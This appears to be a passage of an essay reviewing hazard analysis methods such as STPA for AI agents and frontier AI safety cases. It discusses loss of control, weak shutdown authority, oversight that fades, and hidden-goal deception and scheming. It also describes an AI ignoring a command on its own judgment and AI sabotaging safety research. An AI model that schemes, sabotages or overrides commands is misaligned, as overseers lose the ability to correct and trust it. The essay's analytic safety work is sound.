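A doctor's excessive trust is a cause rather than a hazard, like "brake failure" in Leveson and Thomas's warning. The hazard would be something like a patient having the wrong diagnosis. Researchers already knew about excessive trust and unclear explanations, so listing them isn't evidence that STPA reveals new hazards. STPA did help Hagiwara and colleagues turn these known concerns into specific guidelines for designing the software.

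### AI agents that act for people

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out a task. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapted STPA to an imaginary agent that fixes clashes in a person's calendar. The agent has three tools, which list events, change events and send emails.

Suppose a user books an appointment at a sexual health clinic that clashes with a work meeting. Their AI agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague to explain why, which reveals the appointment. All three tools worked correctly, but using them together caused the harm. Doshi and colleagues look for such problems by asking who the agent affects, what those people value, and how the agent could fail them. Here, the user values privacy, while the colleague wants prompt notice of changes. This leads to two requirements: emails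 must leave out private information unless the user agrees, and the agent must tell everyone attending the meeting about a change.

The researchers then wrote the requirements as precise rules and used software to search a simplified model of the agent for sequences of actions that would break them. The software quickly found leaks of private data when the model had no safeguards. After the safeguards were added, it found no leaks among the sequences it searched, and the agent could still reschedule meetings.

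This is unusually strong support for a claim about an AI system, because the rules hold whatever the language model does. But the rules depend on labels that mark which information is private. If the calendar labels the clinic appointment as public, the agent can reveal it without breaking any rule. The researchers also had not yet built software to enforce the rules on a real agent.

Mylius used STPA to study an agent that helps with research inside an AI company and has access to valuable secrets. He found possible organisational, human and technical causes of a leak. For example, commercial pressure could lead managers to delay a shutdown, and security staff might lack the authority to insist on one. A software command could also fail without anyone knowing, because nothing reports whether it worked.

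Mylius listed 18 hazards but traced only one to its causes, using four unsafe control actions. He picked those four to show a range of causes, so we can't infer from them how common each kind is. He accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes, and he recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers.

### Prompts for thinking about loss of control

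Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, tried to make this kind of analysis easier to repeat. STPA is based on a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Both treat safety as a control problem, so losing control of an AI is the kind of problem STPA is already designed to find.

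The researchers considered a simple control loop in which people direct a system that contains an AI. For each part of the loop, they listed ways an AI could make control fail. An analyst can use the resulting table as a set of prompts, much as a HAZOP team uses guide words.

Some of the causes make people less willing to act. A company may depend on an AI so heavily that nobody will turn it off, or a government may relax its rules after a lucky period without incidents. Others come from limits on the operators' speed and knowledge. If the AI acts much faster than its operators can respond, they have to predict what it will do and may predict badly. They may also choose safeguards for a weaker AI than the one they have. In one less obvious scenario, the AI understands the system better than its operators do and ignores a command because obeying would be dangerous.

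Barrett and colleagues tried out the table on an imagined intelligence agency that uses an AI to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. They report that many rows applied. For instance, staff who check samples of the AI's work might miscalculate its error rate and leave a bad system running.

The example also shows that prompts about causes can't make up for a narrow choice of losses. The analysis lists only one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and one hazard, a threat that nobody has identified. An innocent person whom the AI wrongly flags could suffer badly, but the analysis doesn't cover this, even though the system's goals include keeping false alarms within limits. The researchers don't claim that their table is complete, and they didn't compare it with other methods.

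### Duties with no named owner

In the most ambitious study, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled a whole company, a generic developer of frontier (most capable) AI whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They wanted to know how people might become unable to check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

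Without inside information, the researchers built their picture of the company from laws, reports on particular models, and safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them. They used STPA and two related methods rather than estimating probabilities, partly because there has never been a catastrophic loss of control on which to base an estimate.

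STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) checks a plan for missing controllers and missing feedback. The analyst reads a description of how the system is supposed to operate and, for each task, looks for who does it, what they direct and how they find out whether it is working. In the acne pilot, for example, a plan that let the company suspend prescriptions but didn't say who would make that decision would be missing a controller.

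AI developers don't publish a single plan of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the public sources and turned it into a control structure with 21 rows. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. In four rows, the sources don't say who is responsible for the task:

- keeping the rules on what the AI can access up to date
- assessing the risk of a catastrophe from the company's own use of its models
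- pausing or restricting a model if people lose confidence in it
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk and report incidents, so outsiders might expect that they can check who does this work.

The sources cover technical safeguards at length, but not who writes the rules those safeguards enforce. For example, engineers might keep adding exceptions to a rule about which files an AI agent can open. Each exception may be reasonable, and the software will enforce the rule perfectly, but someone has to notice when the rule as a whole allows too much.

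Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named executive can expand a model's deployment, by allowing temporary use before a full audit, while nobody has the matching power to reduce it. But their own table lists the same executive as able to restrict the scope of deployment. The sources don't name anyone who can pause a model already in use when something seems wrong. That is still a serious gap, since a company would need this power in an emergency.

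The researchers stress that these are gaps in the public record, and a company may have people doing all of these jobs. It could close some of the gaps by publishing its job titles. Combining several companies' documents may also hide gaps, because a duty that only one company has assigned can appear to be covered at all of them.

### Stopping an agent too late

For the STPA, the researchers drew a much simpler control structure, in which safety staff and software engineers direct the AI agent and the agent changes the company's code. They identified six losses, eight hazards and 22 unsafe control actions.

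In one of these, safety staff shut down the agent only after it has produced something harmful. The warning might have reached them late, they might have seen the problem immediately but had to wait for approval, or each person might have assumed that someone else was dealing with it. Even a fairly quick shutdown could fail if other software had already picked up the agent's work and passed it on. Shutting down an agent that was working normally also has a downside, because colleagues may be slower to cooperate the next time.

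A company could act on these findings without knowing how likely each hazard is. For instance, it could hold an unannounced drill and time how long staff take to stop an agent. If staff spend most of that time getting approval, a better warning system won't help much.

### Safeguards that weaken together

FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) traces how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. The analyst divides the work into activities and maps how each activity's result affects the others. Carlucci and colleagues divided the work into six activities, including writing code with an AI agent, reviewing changes, monitoring the agent and setting the rules.

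The most important finding of these analyses is that the same pressures can weaken several safeguards at once. Staff who want to work faster may allow more exceptions, drop alerts that rarely find anything, and spend less time on each review. Suppose a company has three independent checks, each of which misses 10% of dangerous changes. All three would miss about 1 change in 1,000. If these pressures raise each check's miss rate to 20%, all three would miss 8 in 1,000. The figure could be much higher if the checks are not independent and tend to miss the same changes.

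The other three patterns are more specific to AI. A company may switch to a new model overnight while its monitoring still suits the old one. As the agent writes more of the company's code and tests, people may start to judge its new work by standards it helped set. And a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation of a change may just check that the code matches the explanation, which could itself be wrong.

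FRAM works best when analysts watch people do their jobs, because the way people work often differs from the official description. Carlucci and colleagues had only the official descriptions. The method also assumes that everyone is trying to do the work properly, so it doesn't suit an AI that deliberately works against its safeguards. The researchers dropped two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was about ordinary software quality. To their credit, they reported these rejections, which most hazard analysts don't do.

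Researchers could test the pattern about explanations without access to an AI company. They could give programmers the same faulty code to review, show the agent's explanation to only half of them, and compare how many in each group find the fault.

### How much depends on the analyst

Carlucci and colleagues warn that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw the system differently and find different hazards. For example, their own STECA model of the company has 15 controllers and their STPA model has three, because they wanted different levels of detail. The executive who decides whether to deploy an AI model appears only in the STECA model. The STPA model has no command to deploy or withdraw an AI model, so they could not list "deploys the model too early" as an unsafe control action in the STPA.

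Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds study the same system and compare their lists. In their own study, the lead researcher carried out all three analyses and the others reviewed them.

The studies by Mylius and by Carlucci and colleagues come closest to such a comparison, since both cover an AI agent inside a company. Both found that organisational pressures could delay a shutdown and that feedback could go missing. This agreement is mildly encouraging, but the two analyses weren't independent. Carlucci and colleagues cite Mylius's paper and thank him for his comments. Carlucci's colleague Sean Fillingham also co-wrote the study by Barrett and colleagues, who consulted Mylius too.

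Using language models for hazard analysis adds another source of variation. Carlucci and colleagues had a model generate about 250 loss scenarios for their STPA, checked the scenarios, and then had a second copy of the model sort them into 35 general types. They describe the result as a set of candidates rather than a complete list.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis. The hazards include a request to the model that the tool never records, a misleading system description that someone has tampered with, and a report emailed with known errors. Fixing these would make the tool's work easier to check and harder to corrupt, but wouldn't reveal a hazard the model had failed to suggest.

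### Whether the findings are true

Carlucci and colleagues say they haven't confirmed that any of the hazards they list occur in practice. They also decline to rank them, because they have no data on how often things go wrong or how bad the results are. This leaves a company with a long list and no guide to what to fix first.

They argue that tests of the model alone would not have produced their findings. That is true, but it is a weak comparison, because no test of a model could show who has the authority to pause it. A stronger one would be with an experienced security auditor who spent the same amount of time reading the same documents. The aviation studies of STPA at least compared analysts' findings with flaws that had appeared in operation. Nobody has done this for the AI systems described here, and it can't be done for the imaginary ones, which have never operated.

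Carlucci and colleagues suggest that AI developers use their own records to track the number and age of exceptions to the rules, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the time between an alert and a response. They propose that companies publish summaries and show the full figures to an auditor in confidence, since the details could help an attacker.

These figures would show whether the pressure on safeguards was growing, but not whether the safeguards were catching less. To find that out, the company could plant harmless faults in its code every month and record how many each safeguard caught. If the safeguards are weakening together, several catch rates should fall over the same months.

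## Do frontier AI safety cases begin from hazard analysis, and should they?

In their public work, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, start from a short list of catastrophic threats rather than a hazard analysis. They test how close their models are to making each threat possible, then argue that their safeguards keep the risk low. Mylius found in 2025 that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest frameworks still don't name one. Either company may use such a method privately, but outsiders can't check an unpublished analysis.

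There is a good argument for listing a wider range of possible losses before choosing the threats, but a much weaker one for analysing every hazard of a general-purpose model in full.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI choose risks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months and explain how it decided which catastrophic risks to assess. The July 2026 version concentrates on four: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of these weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and AI that speeds up research enough to upset the balance of power.

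In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic prioritizes threats that are likely, could do great damage, and are ones where AI clearly adds to the risk from other technologies. The scenario should also be plausible given history, so Anthropic gives less priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging, unless it has reason to expect AI to change that. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether anyone would get an early warning.

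Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Sabotage is on the list because of this kind of estimate. An AI that quietly altered the results of safety research might not hurt anyone directly. But if it raised the probability of a global catastrophe by half, the expected harm from the sabotage would be about half that from the catastrophe.

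These criteria help a company choose among threats that somebody has already suggested, but not think of new ones. STPA produces candidate threats but no probabilities for ranking them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company uses "a variety of structured processes" to identify risks and develop threat models, but does not describe these processes. The company draws on its own research and consults outside experts, industry bodies and governments. The result is four risk categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

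OpenAI also still uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers the dangerous capabilities it tracks most closely. When it updated the framework, OpenAI gave five criteria for tracking a capability: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Requiring risks to be measurable makes sense if the list is used to choose tests, but it is odd for a list of dangers because it excludes serious hazards that nobody knows how to measure. OpenAI partly addresses this by keeping a separate set of research categories for risks that don't meet all five criteria.

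The two companies sell similar products but have different lists. OpenAI's list includes cyberattacks and manipulation, which are not among Anthropic's four. Anthropic tests its models' cyber abilities thoroughly, so it has clearly considered cyberattacks and given them a different priority. But readers can't tell whether the companies disagree about how likely such attacks are, how much damage they would do, or only how to divide up the categories. Readers could tell if each company published a list of the hazards it considered, with a reason for each one it left out.

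### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to follow a structured process for identifying risks and to describe scenarios in which each risk could occur. They must always consider the four categories on OpenAI's list and look for others.

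Neither appears to require a particular hazard analysis method. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both, and evidently believes it can do so without naming a method.

Legal definitions can also narrow the search for hazards. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. Suppose a chatbot gave bad medical advice that killed 60 people in 60 separate conversations. An STPA team that had listed death as a loss would have to consider this, but a team that began from SB 53's definition could leave it out because no single incident was large enough.

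The EU code covers a broader range of causes. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that it addresses what a model can do, what it tends to do, what tools and access it has, and the setting in which people use it. They find that many companies' frameworks concentrate on the first two and treat access and setting less systematically.

### From a threat to a claim

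For each threat it chooses, Anthropic sets a threshold, usually a description of the capabilities an AI would need before the threat became serious. It then says what a developer whose AI has reached the threshold should be able to argue. The table summarises the thresholds and arguments in the July policy and the ratings Anthropic gave its own models in February.

| Threat | Threshold | What the developer should argue | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
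|---|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | The AI can significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use them | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the AI or stealing it | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | The AI can replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need | Attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe of this kind | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
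| Sabotage | People rely on the AI heavily and give it wide access, and it could plausibly use that access to make a later catastrophe much more likely | The AI won't carry out such sabotage | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | The AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Neither users, nor insiders, nor the AI itself will become likely to cause a catastrophe | Very low |

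The third column lists what a safety engineer would call top claims. For known weapons, the evidence includes filters that block dangerous answers, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model.

However, Anthropic recommends these arguments for the whole industry and says it can't promise to follow the recommendation alone. It reasons that if competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards, a careful company that paused might leave the world less safe. It does promise to require a strong argument, and to delay development if necessary, when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This policy is close to what Greenblatt expected when he doubted that a company would hold back merely because it lacked a good safety case.

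Developers apply the thresholds in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known kinds of weapons but judges that it hasn't reached the threshold for new ones. It says this judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning an AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, from very low to low. It did so because it was uncertain after incidents in which models had behaved unexpectedly during cybersecurity tests.

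A developer can identify a threat and still give a weak argument about it. The February report has about 45 pages on sabotage but only about five on automated research. METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the shorter section did not adequately support its rating of "very low". The rating may still be right. But a longer list of hazards would not have helped, because Anthropic had already identified the threat and needed a better argument.

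### The case for starting from hazards

Feakins and colleagues' strongest objection is that frontier AI safety cases begin too late. A developer typically trains a model, tests it and then argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing terrible. They contrast this with aircraft engineering. Engineers do test what happens when an engine sucks in a bird, but an airliner is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash during testing.

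Starting early also gives a developer more options. Safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, and reduce the risk only if they can't. A developer can remove some dangerous biology from the training data before training a model, but afterward mostly has to stop the model from outputting what it has learned.

A third complaint concerns what counts as a hazard. One influential proposal restricts AI safety cases to catastrophes, which it defines as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model's subtly wrong goal would then become a hazard only when the damage reaches a billion dollars. In STPA, whether something is a hazard doesn't depend on the size of the loss, because the same dangerous state can lead to a small loss on one day and a huge one on another. A team that searched only for catastrophes could overlook the minor incidents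 that would have warned it.

They also point out that advocates of AI safety cases justify the idea by its use in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. If AI developers borrow the name but none of the techniques, that record is not evidence that AI safety cases will work. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show that the AI versions are useless, since a structured argument about a dangerous capability might still help people make a decision.

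To show what they want instead, Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case in GSN. The top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazardous events beneath it are deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and testing while hiding different goals, and a model with CBRN capabilities. For each event, the argument branches into what the developer does during development, at deployment and afterwards, and each branch ends in evidence.

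For CBRN, their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The model learned about weapons from its training text, and there is too much text to remove every dangerous passage.
2. The developer therefore trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, so that it learns to refuse harmful requests. This works imperfectly.
3. The developer adds further training in which the model reasons about written safety rules before it answers.
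4. Some risk remains, and a named person has to decide whether to accept it. That person also has to accept side effects, such as a model that flatters its users more because people gave flattering answers higher ratings.

The fourth step is the most useful addition. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming, or covert pursuit of a model's own goals, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. That reduction would be a success in an ordinary research paper, but in a safety case somebody also has to take responsibility for the scheming that remains.

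The sketch is less helpful as an argument for hazard analysis. Its two hazardous events come from the existing AI safety literature, and developers were already working on both. Feakins and colleagues say these are only two of many, but don't demonstrate a search that would find the others. Their top claim covers every catastrophic impact, while the argument beneath it covers only these two events, so their safety case would need the same side-claim that is missing from the ones they criticise.

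They also have trouble accounting for extinction. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, and the severity of human extinction is infinite, then even a tiny probability gives an infinite risk. They suggest that the British rule of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable eases the problem. Under that rule, a developer may stop when further safety measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm is infinite, so is the value of any reduction in its probability, and the developer could never stop unless someone first put a finite value on extinction.

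### Looking at the whole system

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), who work at York, as do Feakins and colleagues, propose a broader structure in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. It starts from the whole system of which an AI model is a part. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The argument is meant to work for both narrow medical tools and general-purpose models, with effort proportionate to the risk and each claim traceable to its source.

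The main reason to look at the whole system is that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, just as the sepsis alarm's role depended on the hospital. Changes around a model can also matter when the model stays the same. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters over eleven months. Tests of the model's knowledge of biology could not have revealed this, because the gap was in whose exchanges were filtered.

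An STPA analyst would have listed the command "block this answer" and asked when it might be missing, perhaps for each group of users. That would have been a good way to find the gap, but this is easy to say in hindsight, and a simple audit of which accounts had filters would also have found it.

Hazard analysis is difficult for a developer because a general-purpose model becomes part of thousands of systems that the developer never sees. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* suggests a way to divide the work. Its main example is an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. RobotCorp knows how a robot arm could hit someone, but it would need the developer's evidence about whether the agent might deliberately hide a flaw in the code.

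So RobotCorp would analyse its own hazards and use a "component safety case" from the developer for the claims about the model. The researchers behind the example say that frontier developers don't currently provide these to customers. They could work through the example because Google DeepMind had published its argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. A component safety case would still have to provide the evidence that RobotCorp's hazard analysis calls for. That might include evidence about code already installed in robots, which RobotCorp can't make safe by switching off the agent.

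### The case for starting from a few threats

Anthropic defends its short list by arguing that close attention to a few risks is more likely to produce strong safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" across many. Some of those safeguards will also work against other threats. For example, security that stops a terrorist from stealing a model will also stop a criminal from stealing it.

Arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one threat has a 1% chance of killing a million people, and 50 lesser threats each have a 10% chance of killing 100. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 for the large threat and 500 for the 50 lesser ones combined. A company that can deal with either the large threat or the 50 lesser ones, but not both, should choose the large one. But the calculation includes only threats that someone has thought of. If a search had a 10% chance of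 revealing a second threat as bad as the first, that possible threat would account for 1,000 expected deaths, twice the total for the 50 lesser ones.

Another objection is that models change too fast for hazard analysis. Google's STPA pilot took five months, and Anthropic can publish a new risk report after three, so an analysis on that schedule could be out of date before it was finished. This is a serious problem for analysing a particular model, but a much smaller one for analysing the company around it, because the people who can shut down a model and the feedback they receive don't necessarily change with each release. A team could keep most of the control structure and revise the parts that the new model affects, as was necessary at each stage of the Utah example.

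Older methods also fit general-purpose AI badly. Ziosi and colleagues say that HAZOP, FMEA and similar techniques were developed for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour. HAZOP looks for deviations from intended use, so it is hard to apply to a model that has no single intended use and that people use to write poems, diagnose rashes and manage warehouses. Fishbone diagrams, which work backwards from an unwanted event to its possible causes, can help with uncertain risks but work poorly for effects such as competition between developers. Ready-made lists of AI risks reduce the chance of missing an obvious one, but take a long time to write and can look more complete than they are.

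STPA handles software and organisations better, but a team using it needs something like a threat model within the first few hours. Mylius says a team can use threat modelling to list the hazards, and his own demonstration started from an existing threat model. Presenting hazard analysis and threat models as rivals is therefore misleading.

Developers can also find weaknesses in their own organisations without naming a hazard analysis method. In the February report, Anthropic says that employees usually see certain commands before its coding agent runs them, but that this review appears weak even against simple tricks. Almost no command turns out to be malicious, so people stop being careful. A second AI model watches at least 10% of the agent's actions for most staff and raises about 10,000 flags a week. Other models filter and summarise these flags, and a researcher reads the summaries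 and about 20 full transcripts. The report is candid about how human oversight fades, which is the kind of weakness an STPA team looks for.

### Why self-driving cars are easier

Car makers do begin from hazards. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, engineers identify hazardous events and rate each one by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could regain control. The ratings give a safety level from A to D, which determines how rigorous the later work must be. Mylius notes that developers of self-driving cars have also used STPA.

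A car's brakes get a high safety level because of what happens when they fail on a motorway. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels have a similar name but depend on what a model can do, largely regardless of where anyone uses it. Feakins and colleagues suggest that frontier AI could adopt industry standards for individual hazards, like those for cars.

It would be unfair to expect AI developers simply to copy the car industry. A self-driving car has one job, and most of its serious hazards end in a collision. Engineers have a century of crash records to help estimate severity and frequency. Other regulated industries can be even more exact. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation guidance under which failures that prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could currently defend a figure like that for sabotage by an AI. Developers use capability thresholds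 instead, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that these thresholds show only that harm is possible and leave out much of what determines how likely it is.

### Using hazard analysis as a check

Mylius takes a middle position: he thinks STPA could complement a developer's thresholds, tests and emergency procedures, or check whether they cover enough. A company could keep its existing safety case and ask a separate team to analyse the same system using STPA. If the team found 40 loss scenarios and the safety case already addressed 30, reviewers would have ten specific scenarios to ask the developer about. The team could start with the most serious losses and stop when the results no longer justified the time.

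This would take fairly little work and wouldn't delay a release unless it found something. It also avoids asking the people who wrote the argument to look for its gaps. But how much it could find depends on where the second team starts. Mylius, for example, took the threat in his demonstration, an AI agent stealing company secrets, from a published sketch of a safety case, so his analysis could not have shown that the sketch addressed the wrong threat.

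His list of losses is narrow too. All six are losses to the company: stolen intellectual property, lost productivity, reputational damage, financial loss, legal trouble and disrupted operations. Mylius says that a full analysis might include others, such as harm to national security. If a company checked its safety case against only these six, the case could pass without anyone considering harm to people outside the company.

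The most sensible compromise is to do the first step of STPA before choosing the threats, and the later steps only for the threats that matter most. Anthropic, for example, could ask its staff, its customers and people who don't use its products which losses they consider unacceptable. It could then apply its existing criteria to the list and publish a one-sentence reason for each loss it decided not to pursue, including those from cyberattacks. This might take weeks rather than months, and most of the list would still apply to the next model.

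Mylius goes further and says that nobody can be highly confident in a safety case without a systematic search for hazards. This is plausible for an argument that claims to cover every serious risk, but less clear for a narrow claim that developers can test directly, such as that a model can't help a beginner make a known chemical weapon. A systematic search can also leave people far too confident, as the aircraft battery and space shuttle cases showed.

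### What researchers say is missing

Among the unsolved problems, Ziosi and colleagues class the neglect of access, settings and human behaviour as a failure to apply what people already know. A company could correct much of that without new research. Risks that arise from complicated interactions or have no precedent are harder to find because established methods don't handle them well. Incident databases offer limited help, since most rely on voluntary reports and tend to contain incidents that attracted attention.

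AI developers also often lack evidence about how reliable their safeguards are. When a HAZOP team lists a relief valve as a safeguard, engineers know from long experience how often relief valves fail. Many AI safeguards are too new to have such a record. A developer could therefore identify the right hazard, name a reasonable safeguard and still have little idea how much risk remains.

The people who approve a release may not understand the safety case either. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* attributes this risk to the pressure on companies to decide quickly and to the use of AI to write some of the documents. In the past, a team had to understand the system to write a good safety case, but a model can now produce a coherent one that nobody at the company fully understands.

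The researchers propose that decision-makers write a short assurance case about their own understanding. It would claim that they know enough to make the decision, with evidence that they can explain the argument, reason with it, challenge it and revise it, and can predict what would happen in new situations. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. The researchers devised tests for these abilities but haven't yet given them to any decision-makers.

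The same concern applies to hazard analysis. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If a model produced 250 loss scenarios and another model checked that the safety case addressed them all, those two people could approve a thorough analysis without learning much from it. One way to test what they had learned would be to describe a situation that the documents don't cover, such as a new group of users for whom the filters are switched off, and ask them who would notice it and who could stop it.
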